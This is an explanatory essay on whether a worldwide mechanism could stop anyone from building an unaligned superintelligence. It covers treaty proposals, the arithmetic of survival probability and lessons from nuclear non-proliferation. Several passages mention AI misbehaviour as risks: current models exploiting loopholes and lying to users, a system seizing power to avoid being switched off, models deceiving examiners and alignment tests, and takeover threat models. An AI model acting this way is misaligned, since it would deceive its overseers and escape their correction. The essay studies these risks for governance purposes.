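# Preventing an unaligned superintelligence worldwide: what a non-proliferation mechanism would have to achieve

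## What would have to be prevented, and why building a safe system does not suffice

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical, though many leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Some researchers expect that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone or permanently take control away from people, and they have drafted schemes to prevent anyone in the world from building one. These schemes borrow heavily from arms control, combining rules on what anyone may develop with monitoring of the hardware and penalties or force against violators. Such a prevention mechanism has to reach every possible developer, because a safe superintelligence in one place does not by itself stop somebody from building an unsafe one elsewhere.

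### Training, running and checking a model

A current AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Leading models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. An automated training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers. It feeds the network data, scores its outputs and adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the outputs improve. Running the model means applying the finished parameters to new inputs, such as a user's question. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, but anyone with a copy of the finished parameters can run it on much less hardware.

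Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. At that peak speed, which real runs do not reach, one H100 would need about 128 years for the DeepSeek-R1 run, and a thousand would need about 47 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran can calculate an upper limit on the training done there. This is one form of verification, in which other parties check that a state or company is keeping the rules.

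Alignment is harder to quantify. The essay *Alignment is not enough* uses a modest definition, under which an AI is aligned if people can get it to do what they want and it does not try to do things that almost nobody would want, such as gathering power so that its creators cannot switch it off. An unaligned system pursues goals that its makers or humanity did not intend and would not accept. The essay reserves the term "strong alignment" for an AI that follows what humans collectively value, which would require settling hard questions of moral philosophy first. Under the modest definition, an AI that carries out a terrorist's orders still counts as aligned, so solving alignment would not solve the problem of misuse.

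### The second-system argument

The case for worldwide prevention can be made even if somebody will work out how to build a safe superintelligence. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines a careful developer who solves the very hard problem of making an AI that never hurts anyone and never builds another AI that does, and then switches it on. A second developer sees how well it works and wants one too, but gets the safety work wrong, and everyone dies. Dynomight compares the situation to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some discovery might be so destructive and so easy to use that society as now organised could not survive it.

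Written out, the argument has five steps.

1. A superintelligence is dangerous by default: it is safe only if its makers do something difficult to make it so.
2. A careful developer may manage this and build a safe one.
3. That success leaves everyone else as free and as able to build a superintelligence as they were before.
4. Sooner or later a developer who is careless, hurried or malicious builds one without the safeguards.
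5. One such system can be fatal to everyone, and the safe system does not neutralise it.

It follows that survival depends on stopping every unsafe system, for as long as anyone is able to build one.

Publishing a method for building aligned AI may not be enough to stop others from building an unaligned one. *Alignment is not enough* illustrates this with an invented company, Onus, which announces an aligned AI together with a "certificate" of its alignment. If the method works at any level of capability, rivals lose nothing by adopting it. But given the state of research, the essay treats a method that guarantees alignment only up to some level of capability as more plausible. A competitor who wants market share then has a reason to exceed that level, where the guarantee no longer holds and the danger begins. Onus might have a lead of only a few months in which to respond.

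*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, an essay posted on two AI research forums, uses the same reasoning to argue for regulation. It considers three ways to prevent a catastrophe from unaligned superintelligence. First, the first aligned superintelligence could carry out a "pivotal act" that makes further AI development impossible, the stock example being to melt the world's AI chips. Second, aligned systems could protect humanity from unaligned ones indefinitely. Third, governments could restrict access to the hardware or data that advanced AI requires. The author favours the third because the leading laboratories do not appear to plan a pivotal act, and because he or she expects attack to beat defence, which would defeat the second. A regime able to keep almost everyone away from advanced AI could also keep the leading laboratories away from it.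 The essay argues that humanity would then be safe without solving alignment, which would be needed only to gain the benefits of superintelligence.

That last step holds only if the restrictions never lapse. Scher and colleagues also want a global halt, but they intend it to last only until researchers have solved the critical alignment problems, which could take decades. The forum essay makes a good case for working on regulation first. Its case for treating alignment as dispensable is weaker, because a world that never solves alignment must run the prevention mechanism permanently.

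### The premises and who rejects them

The case for prevention assumes that alignment does not come automatically. Scher and colleagues support this premise by noting that training produces a model's parameters, that nobody can set a goal by editing them, and that nobody can say with certainty how a model will act in situations unlike its training. They add that current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. These failures show that present methods do not reliably produce the intended behaviour, but the claim that a far more capable system would fail lethally is an extrapolation from them.

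The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the extrapolation and argues that superintelligent machines will have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation. Semafor reports similar criticism from AI accelerationists, who want faster development and deny that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. But the second-system argument does not depend on that outcome being inevitable. LeCun's claim would refute it only if it held for every design anyone might try, including those that give a system such a desire on purpose or by accident.

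The next premise is that a single unsafe system can be fatal. Scher and colleagues build this into their legal definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI capable of planning and successfully carrying out the destruction of humanity. That settles the matter for the treaty text, but there are only judgements on whether anyone could build such a system and how soon. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, put the probability of catastrophe at 20% in the same year. Nobody has a method for checking these figures, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would be intolerable in any other field of public safety.

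Opponents of this premise rely on resilience. A reader who replied to dynomight holds that preventing all harmful AI is basically impossible in the long run, and that the attempt would burden ethical developers while underground ones evade it. The reader would rather put the effort into tracking new pathogens and radioactive materials. Dynomight's own essay tests this idea by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Society could limit the damage by abolishing cities. If people were spread at the average density of the continental United States, about 43 per square kilometre, a blast with a radius of 3 kilometres would catch some 1,200 of them. This would be a terrible sacrifice, but it would work because a bomb does the same thing every time. A hostile superintelligence could adapt. If people split into isolated cells of five million to contain an engineered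 virus, it could design a virus that birds carry. Scher and colleagues concede that defenders may eventually win in some fields, as with the hardening of computer networks, but they expect a period in which attackers have the new tools and defenders have not yet caught up. Resilience would suffice only if humanity could survive every such period.

The remaining premise, that a safe system does not neutralise an unsafe one, has been disputed most directly. One commenter on the forum essay thought that even a single aligned AI would make the world much safer, since it could help to detect and stop the others. The author partly agreed. Stopping people from building AI would usually mean acting against their will, which only a state can do lawfully, so the aligned AI would become an instrument of regulation and would reduce the risk "somewhat". Others hope for a guardian AI strong enough to do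 the job alone, but dynomight objects that whatever makes a guardian safe may also make it slower or narrower than an unrestricted rival. The disagreement depends on how much capability a system loses by being made safe and how long a lead the first builder would have, both of which are unknown.

The argument also assumes that other builders are close behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the American frontier in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next actor would reach it in perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates cover only the time to reach the present frontier, and they say it is unclear how far superintelligence is from there.

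### A total ban or licensed builders

Anyone who accepts the argument can still aim for either a total ban on building superintelligence or a licensing system that allows only approved builders to do so. The forum essay is right that both would need most of the same mechanisms, since both require control over everyone without a licence. Licensing appeals to people who expect great benefits from superintelligence, and it would require fewer concessions from the companies and states now in the lead.

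But licensing also requires a test of alignment that inspectors can trust. The test would have to show how a system will behave in conditions that inspectors cannot stage, such as having real power, and it would have to stay valid as the system became more capable. It would also have to work on a system that deceives its examiners. *Alignment is not enough* warns that the tools researchers use to look inside models might fail on those that are good enough at deception. Rival governments would all have to believe the result. Finally, if a finished superintelligence fails the test, the dangerous system already exists, which is why Scher and colleagues insist that the world must stop before anyone has trained one.

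No test exists that can show whether an advanced AI is aligned. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Most proposals therefore restrict capability, or the inputs that produce it. A limit on training measured in FLOP is a crude substitute for judging a system's goals, since it also forbids large models that would have been harmless, but inspectors from hostile states can agree on a count. Under the draft treaty, unauthorised development beyond its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a developer could not escape by pleading good motives or ignorance of what the training run would produce.

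Two bills from September 2026 handle the choice differently. The British one, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, was written by the campaigning organisation ControlAI and introduced in Parliament by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. It defines a superintelligence as a system able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Meaning to produce benefits or following a voluntary safety code is not a defence. Because nobody can safely test whether a system meets the definition, the bill also covers precursors, such as computing capacity, skill at cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support the bill.

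The American bill combines the two approaches. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence outright and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process for it. Those lesser systems would then need approval. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so the ban would apply well before AI substantially exceeded humans at everything.

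The best-known call for prohibition is conditional. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, asks for a prohibition on development until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep the technology safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. It has more than 71,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own release, lists the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, alongside the political commentator Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the release that this was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures. The text supports his reading, since it would forbid superintelligence now and permit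 it once the conditions are met. It leaves the scientific community to judge safety but does not indicate what evidence ought to persuade scientists. This omission probably helps explain the statement's broad support, because people who expect the condition to be met in ten years can sign alongside people who expect it never to be met.

### The main proposals

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the fullest draft plan for a worldwide halt. Under their proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training, track AI chips and restrict research until superintelligence can be built safely. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends a slower, supervised path on which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total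 research transparency would be nice* describes this plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe, without fear that the other will race ahead.

Deterrence would not require a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states should answer any rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres. They believe that the AI superpowers already face this threat from one another. In their scheme, a rival's grab for power triggers the sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that fear of a misaligned system could also move states to sabotage, but they would have to regard a careless project as a threat even when its owner had no hostile aim.

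## How reliable prevention would have to be

If one unaligned superintelligence can kill everyone, a prevention mechanism has to stop nearly every attempt to build one. Few technologies require such reliable prevention. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), thought that imperfect rules might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that with self-replicating nanobots "even a single breach could be terminal". The second-system argument implies that superintelligence is like the nanobots in this respect. The reliability required depends mainly on how long the mechanism has to last.

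### From a yearly rate to a chance of survival

Let p be the annual failure rate, the chance that the mechanism lets one dangerous system through in a given year. Let T be the number of years for which it must hold. If p never changes, if the years are independent of one another and if any failure is fatal, then

chance of survival = (1 − p)^T

If a prevention mechanism has a probability p of failing each year, and a single failure would kill everyone, humanity's chance of survival is multiplied by 1 − p every year. With an illustrative failure rate of 1% a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten years and a 61% chance of surviving fifty.

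The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with a chosen target. The targets and periods here are illustrative.

| Years the mechanism must hold | For a 50% chance of survival | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% a year | 1.05% a year | 0.10% a year |
| 50 | 1.4% | 0.21% | 0.020% |
| 100 | 0.69% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | 0.011% | 0.0010% |

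When the total acceptable risk is small, dividing it by the number of years gives the approximate risk allowed each year. A 10% risk over 50 years allows about 0.2% a year, or one failure in roughly 500 years. A 90% chance of success is a lenient target, because Scher and colleagues regard a 10% chance of extinction as intolerable. Cutting the risk to 1% over the same 50 years would require a mechanism that fails about once in 5,000 years.

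Counting attempts instead of years gives a similar result. Suppose, again for illustration, that developers make 20 independent attempts, each of which would be fatal if it went ahead. A mechanism with a 99% chance of stopping each attempt has an 82% chance of stopping all 20. At 90% per attempt, which would be a very good rate for police solving burglaries, the chance falls to 12%. A 90% chance of stopping all 20 would require about 99.5% per attempt.

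### What the failure rate consists of

A single number for p hides what a government could do about it. It helps to split p into three factors:

- the attempt rate, meaning how many serious attempts developers make each year;
- the miss rate, meaning the chance that the mechanism fails to stop an attempt in time;
- the success rate, meaning the chance that an attempt which escapes the mechanism ends in an unaligned superintelligence.

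When p is small, it is approximately the product of the three. With invented figures of two attempts a year, a miss rate of 5% and a success rate of 10%, p = 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1% a year, which gives the 61% chance of surviving fifty years.

To raise the chance of surviving fifty years to 90% by better detection and enforcement alone, a government would have to cut the miss rate from 5% to about 1%. Halving all three factors would reduce p to 0.125% a year and raise the chance to 94%. Combining several kinds of control makes sense because three moderate improvements can achieve more than one very large one, and most controls act on more than one factor.

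| Part of the mechanism | Effect on the attempt rate | Effect on the miss rate | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training, tracking of chips | Fewer groups can get enough chips | Missing chips point to a secret project | A small hidden stock supports only a small training run |
| Detection of secret projects | The prospect of discovery deters some developers | Inspectors find projects earlier | None |
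| Restrictions on research and on the spread of models | Fewer people know how to try | Little | Violators start from weaker methods |
| Enforcement | Penalties deter companies and states | Governments end a project within the response window | None |
| Alignment research | None, or an increase if builders feel safer | None | Some systems that escape the mechanism turn out to be safe |

The miss rate includes projects that inspectors fail to find and projects that they find but governments fail to stop within the response window. If, for illustration, inspectors find 95% of projects early enough and governments then stop 95% of those, the mechanism stops only about 90% of all projects. When a state leaves the agreement openly, detection is not a problem, and the miss rate depends only on whether other states can and will act.

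The success rate covers everything that could still save humanity after prevention has failed. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four such safeguards as layers in a "Swiss cheese" model, which safety engineers use for barriers that each have holes. A dangerous system may be scientifically too hard to build, humanity may ban it, its goals may be compatible with human survival, or people may detect and disable it. Humanity survives if any layer holds, so its chances depend on how reliable each layer is and whether the layers fail independently.

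Suppose that prevention and alignment each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. If the same cause defeats both, they fail together one time in ten. The failures may well share a cause, because a team that hides from inspectors also gives up outside review of its safety work and rushes for fear of discovery. An alignment success rate estimated from the safety record of open laboratories would therefore probably be too high for the projects that escape prevention.

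### Testing the assumptions

Most attempts would fail even if nobody stopped them, because the developers would run out of chips, money or ideas. The 12% chance of getting through 20 attempts is therefore too low, since it was calculated as if every attempt that isn't stopped were fatal. If only one in twenty of the unstopped attempts would succeed, a mechanism that stops 90% of attempts has a 90% chance of getting through all 20 without a disaster. But the success rate can rise as methods improve, and if it reached one in two, that chance would fall to 36%. These figures are illustrative, but nobody can judge whether a stopping rate is adequate without knowing how hard superintelligence is to build.

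Attempts are also linked to one another. If all 20 developers use the same trick to hide their chips, and there is a 90% chance that inspectors know the trick, inspectors will catch either everyone or no one. Each attempt still has a 10% chance of escaping, but the chance of catching all 20 is 90%, compared with 12% if the attempts were independent. For a given average chance of escape, links between attempts make prevention more reliable, because the first failure is already fatal and later ones make no difference. Links between layers of protection make it less reliable.

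Attempts can also become more frequent because countries react to each other. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a simple model of two countries. From one country's point of view, the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush then has a reason to rush too. If it expects restraint, it may be better off holding back, even without outside enforcement. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation and competition can both be stable. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, warns that real governments may depart from the model, especially if one of them does not believe in the danger. Under these conditions, the attempt rate could stay near zero for years and then jump when one government stops trusting another in a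 crisis. A constant p averages over these periods, so it doesn't show when the mechanism would be under most strain.

Lowering one of the three factors can also raise another. Suppose developers make ten attempts a year. Eight come from amateurs, whom inspectors always catch, and two come from well-hidden state projects, which inspectors miss one time in five. The average miss rate is 4%. If stiffer penalties deter all the amateurs, the attempt rate falls by 80%, but the average miss rate rises to 20%, so p does not change. Officials who judged the mechanism by the number of violations would wrongly conclude that it had become five times safer.

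Nobody knows the true annual failure rate, p. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The chance of surviving fifty years is 95% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher one, so the overall chance is the average of the two, 51%. Averaging the rates first, to 2.55%, and then calculating the chance of survival gives only 27%. That is too low because it applies a 2.55% risk to every year, when the true risk may be only 0.1%. The 51% combines two very different possibilities, and humanity would badly need to know whether its mechanism was very good or very bad.

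Experience would only slowly show which rate was right. If twenty years passed without a disaster, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of the low rate from 50% to 73%, leaving a 27% chance that the mechanism was failing at 5% a year. Bostrom warns against inferring resilience from past survival, since nobody is left to observe the histories that ended badly. He also says that existential risks differ from other risks in part because trial and error is futile. Engineers usually learn a failure rate by observing failures, which they could not do here. The attempts that inspectors caught would provide some evidence, especially if the inspectors recorded how late they caught each one. A friendly government could also hide mock projects to see how many the inspectors found, though a real violator might well hide its project better.

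The remaining assumption is that any failure is fatal. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the philosopher Leonard Dung's point that their list of ways to survive may be incomplete, so their method gives an upper bound on the risk. Dung's example is a world with many superhuman systems, in which aligned ones restrain the unaligned. They are willing to add this as a fifth way to survive, but they caution that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, that an unaligned one might easily destroy humanity even with aligned ones present, and that the aligned ones might be less capable. They doubt that the omission makes their estimate of the risk much too high. In the survival formula, (1 − p)^T is therefore the chance that no dangerous system gets through, and the chance of human survival is at least that high.

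### Temporary and permanent prevention

If the yearly failure rate p stays constant at any level above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time. At 1% a year, it falls below 1% within five hundred years. Permanent prevention is possible in theory, but only if the failure rate keeps falling. If the rate were 1% a year in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the chance of survival would never drop below about 82%.

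Technical progress is likely to raise p instead, because better methods and cheaper chips would let more groups make an attempt. If a mechanism's annual chance of failure is 0.1% in the first decade and doubles every decade, it has a 99% chance of lasting ten years but only a 73% chance of lasting fifty. Almost half of the fifty-year risk comes in the last decade. Both sequences are illustrative, but in the long run whether p rises or falls matters more than its starting value.

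A mechanism that has to last only until researchers have solved alignment can therefore be much less reliable. If they needed ten years, a failure rate of 1.05% a year would give a 90% chance of success. For the same chance over a thousand years, the rate would have to be about a hundred times lower. A temporary mechanism could also rely on things that may not last, such as the small number of factories able to make advanced chips. Bostrom thought it exceedingly difficult to make a ban watertight, but he limited the claim to technologies "that do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants". Training a leading AI model does rely on such plants at present, so his pessimism applies with less force until that changes.

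Past efforts to stop a technology also seem to have delayed it more often than they ended it. Cappelen and colleagues looked for cases in which unrest over automation had stopped a technology for good and found mostly temporary delays, with the Luddites' campaign against textile machinery the best-known failure. They found one lasting exception in New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because governments have less reason to keep up a ban when a technology threatens jobs than when it threatens everyone's life.

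Carlsmith thinks that even limited or short-lived restraint can make a significant difference, because safety research takes time even if AI systems do most of it. In his view, a developer that reaches each new stage before knowing how to make it safe will fail. One form of restraint that requires no treaty is "burning a lead", in which the leading developer slows down and uses the time to work on safety, though only for as long as its lead lasts.

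Temporary prevention has to leave room for the research that is supposed to end it, and Carlsmith criticises the most extreme shutdowns for failing to address this difficulty. Allowing more research could raise the failure rate, since work on safety may also reveal how to build more capable systems, but it could also shorten the wait. In an invented example, a strict regime has a 0.2% chance of failing each year and delays the solution of alignment for 60 years, while a looser one has a 0.5% chance of failing each year and has to last only 15. The chance of reaching a solution without a failure is 89% under the strict regime and 93% under the looser one. With other figures, the strict regime would be safer. The comparison depends on how much faster alignment research would go under looser rules, which nobody can estimate with any confidence.

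Solving alignment would not by itself end the need for prevention. In Bostrom's nanotechnology example, states limit the dangerous machines "temporarily but effectively" until they have deployed reliable countermeasures against an attack. Their rules can then lapse because an attack would no longer be fatal. According to the second-system argument, a method for building aligned AI is not such a countermeasure, because others could ignore it. To end the danger, the solution would also have to change the factors behind p. It could lower the success rate if it were so cheap that almost every builder adopted it, or lower the miss rate if aligned systems became good enough at finding violators.

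### Casper's argument about perpetual risk

The AI researcher Stephen Casper reached a similar conclusion in late 2022. Casper, in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, allows that AI safety may have a solution that somebody needs to find only once, but argues that a lot besides alignment would have to go right. He writes about transformative AI (TAI), by which he means systems powerful enough to do catastrophically dangerous things. Whoever controls such systems, whether people, institutions or AIs, makes up what he calls the TAI regime. He lists five requirements for this regime:

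1. Exclusivity: it keeps out everyone who would cause havoc if they joined.
2. Benevolence: it tries to secure a good and stable future rather than selfish or short-sighted goals.
3. Stability: nobody overthrows it, and it does not decay into something worse.
4. Alignment: its own AI systems do not themselves cause major risks.
5. Resilience: society can respond to disasters and survive them.

Casper expects the probability of perpetual risk to rise substantially to the extent that any of these five conditions is missing. Alignment work supplies only one of them. Exclusivity and benevolence depend largely on making unsafe AI harder to build, for example through regulators, audits and control of the hardware supply. Stability and resilience depend on being able to respond when things go wrong. He concludes that governance may deserve at least as much effort as alignment, and admits that his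 own work was on alignment.

His evidence that each requirement is hard to meet is uneven. On exclusivity, he points out that several companies released similar image and video generators within about eight months in 2022, so the first to develop a powerful system may have rivals right behind it. This fits the short leads that Scher and colleagues estimate. Excluding those rivals could be illegal, or could require somebody to make a sacrifice for everyone's benefit. On benevolence, he offers little more than the observation that companies often take risks with the planet when they can profit from it.

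He cites the Republic of Venice as an example of stability, describing it as the longest-lasting continuous government in history, at 1,100 years. If we count that as one collapse in 1,100 years, the annual rate is about 0.09%. A regime that reliable would have a 96% chance of lasting fifty years and about a 40% chance of lasting a thousand. But Venice holds the record, and most governments did far worse, so even the fifty-year figure is too high for a typical one. A prevention mechanism could survive a change of government in one member state, but the example suggests that political collapse alone could account for the whole permitted failure rate.

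A commenter, presumably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano because he refers to *Handling destructive technology* as his own work, doubted that this problem is about AI at all. He argued that transformative AI is only one source of the power to destroy or to protect. If future inventions make irreversible destruction ever easier, humanity needs a general way to govern them, and measures against one technology only postpone that need. *Handling destructive technology* (Christiano, 2016) had already applied this argument to technical work. It described solving AI control as "delaying the inevitable" need for global coordination, but said that doing so still seems to have a high impact. According to the comment, delay could be so valuable because solving alignment gives humanity an unknown amount of time before the next danger, and the longer that time is, the more political change can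 happen.

Casper answered that many of the useful measures, such as auditing models and influencing the chip supply, are specific to AI and somewhat neglected, and he declined to say which kind of governance matters more. The objection seems right on the general point. If new technologies that can end civilisation keep arriving, p has to include all of them and does not fall to zero once the world has dealt with AI. This strengthens the case for delay, since institutions may improve in the meantime, but weakens any claim that a treaty on superintelligence would end the danger for good.

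A second commenter thought that solving alignment might also solve the problem of benevolence, because a method for making a vastly more capable party serve a weaker one should also make governments serve their citizens. Casper agreed in part, since cheaper safety would help well-meaning developers compete, but he did not think this would solve the problem, because an aligned AI could still serve a terrorist.

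Artificial general intelligence (AGI) might make a regime less fragile over time, but a regime that exists to prevent such AI could not use it, and one that allowed it would first have to solve alignment. The report *AGI and lock-in* considers how AGI could keep institutions stable for very long periods. It names foreign intervention, ageing and death, internal rebellion and changes that favour new values as past sources of instability, and discusses digital error correction and redundancy as ways to preserve an institution's goals. If these methods worked, the regime's failure rate could fall over time, as it must for the regime to last permanently.

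Casper's requirements are also in tension. He thinks there may be a decent amount of time between the creation of a dangerous AI and extinction, because an AI would find it hard to gain influence for some of the same reasons that people, companies and countries do. If so, resilience could make up for some failures of exclusivity, and the mechanism would not need to be nearly perfect. In a later interview with Shapira, he was relatively unworried about extinction from a rogue superintelligence and more concerned about a handful of companies with extremely powerful AI, though he still wanted to slow development. The exclusivity his earlier argument requires would itself leave only a few actors with the technology.

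## What nuclear non-proliferation achieved, and where the comparison fails

Governments have tried to keep nuclear weapons from spreading since 1945, which is the longest anyone has run something like a prevention mechanism. Campaigners against superintelligence find this record encouraging. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that the method "has worked before", because more than eighty years have passed without a large-scale nuclear war. That is a reasonable test for nuclear weapons, but superintelligence could kill everyone the first time somebody builds it, so the relevant test here is how often another country acquired nuclear weapons.

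### The treaty and the inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It is a bargain between two classes of member. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and in return kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

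The NPT limited how many countries had nuclear weapons but did little to limit how many weapons they built. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached around 70,000. A halt to superintelligence would have to bind the leading powers, which the NPT never did.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections, which it calls safeguards. States report their nuclear material, and inspectors check the reports by measuring samples, sealing containers and filming storage areas. In October 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year, at over 1,400 facilities (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). Inspections are most limited in the states that have nuclear weapons. The agency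 inspects only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the agency had to decide how much missing material matters. Its unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which nobody can exclude the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, gives the values in use:

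- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, in which that isotope makes up at least 20%;
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can explode.

These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are not the smallest masses that can sustain an explosion.

The agency also aims to notice a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of the same materials inside spent reactor fuel within three months, and of less enriched uranium within a year. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency cautiously assumes a cheating state has already built its secret conversion plants, tested the process and assembled every other part of the bomb. Detection should then take about as long as turning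 the material into a weapon. But the agency estimates that plutonium metal could become bomb parts in seven to ten days, so meeting the one-month goal could still be too late for a response.

Safeguards originally focused on material that states had declared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to safeguards agreements. It requires states that accept it to report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of key equipment. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust samples, which can reveal traces of enrichment. By the IAEA's count, 136 states had accepted it by about 2021, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements in force.

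Exporting countries added their own controls. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on lists of material and equipment that they will sell only under certain conditions. The rules are voluntary, each government enforces them through its own export law, and in 2008 the group exempted India from one of its main conditions.

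### Who got the bomb, and who was caught

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four when he spoke and seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Today there are nine: the five recognized as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

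Many other states stopped before they had built a weapon. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their plans, Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors, and American pressure ended programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Taiwan's last effort collapsed in 1988 after a senior scientist working for American intelligence left with its secrets. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was not the only reason for this restraint, since alliances, changes of government and lack of interest also kept states from building weapons. But it gave them some assurance that their neighbours were abstaining too.

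Five treaty members show how well the regime found violations.

| Country | What the government hid | How others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment by several methods, partly at a site that inspectors visited | Inspectors gained free access after Iraq's defeat in 1991 |
| North Korea | Plutonium production, and later an enrichment plant | Inspectors noticed discrepancies in 1992; the government showed the plant to American visitors in 2010 |
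| Libya | Centrifuges and a bomb design from a smuggling network | Western intelligence tracked the purchases, and Libya renounced the programme in 2003 |
| Syria | A reactor in the desert | Israeli intelligence identified it before Israel bombed it in 2007 |
| Iran | Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | An exiled opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002; Western governments exposed Fordow in 2009 |

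Routine inspection found only the North Korean discrepancies. Intelligence services, exiles and a lost war exposed most of the other violations. But no state is known to have built its first bomb from material secretly removed from an inspected site. Inspections closed off that route, so violators built in places that nobody was inspecting. Monitoring declared data centres would probably push violators to undeclared sites too, so a non-proliferation mechanism would also need a separate way to find secret projects.

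North Korea also shows that prevention can fail even when detection succeeds. Inspectors caught the discrepancies fourteen years before the country's first nuclear test in 2006. North Korea then agreed to a freeze in exchange for aid, but the deal collapsed, and the country openly left the treaty in 2003. Other governments knew of the danger throughout but never found an effective response that they were willing to carry out.

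The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran the smuggling network that supplied Libya. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor of a European enrichment company and used them to build up Pakistan's nuclear programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops in several countries to make parts that export controls did not catch. Intelligence services broke up the network in 2003 and 2004, when Pakistan had already been a nuclear power for well over a decade.

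### Bombing nuclear programmes

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started up. Iraq turned to enrichment at secret sites and put far more money and staff into it, so the raid removed one route to a bomb but made the remaining ones harder to monitor. The result was better in Syria, which never rebuilt the reactor Israel bombed in 2007, though inspectors waited many years for an explanation of it. According to the Turkish newspaper Dünya, Grossi announced in September 2026 that the open questions about the Assad government's nuclear work had been settled, and he credited the new Syrian authorities' openness.

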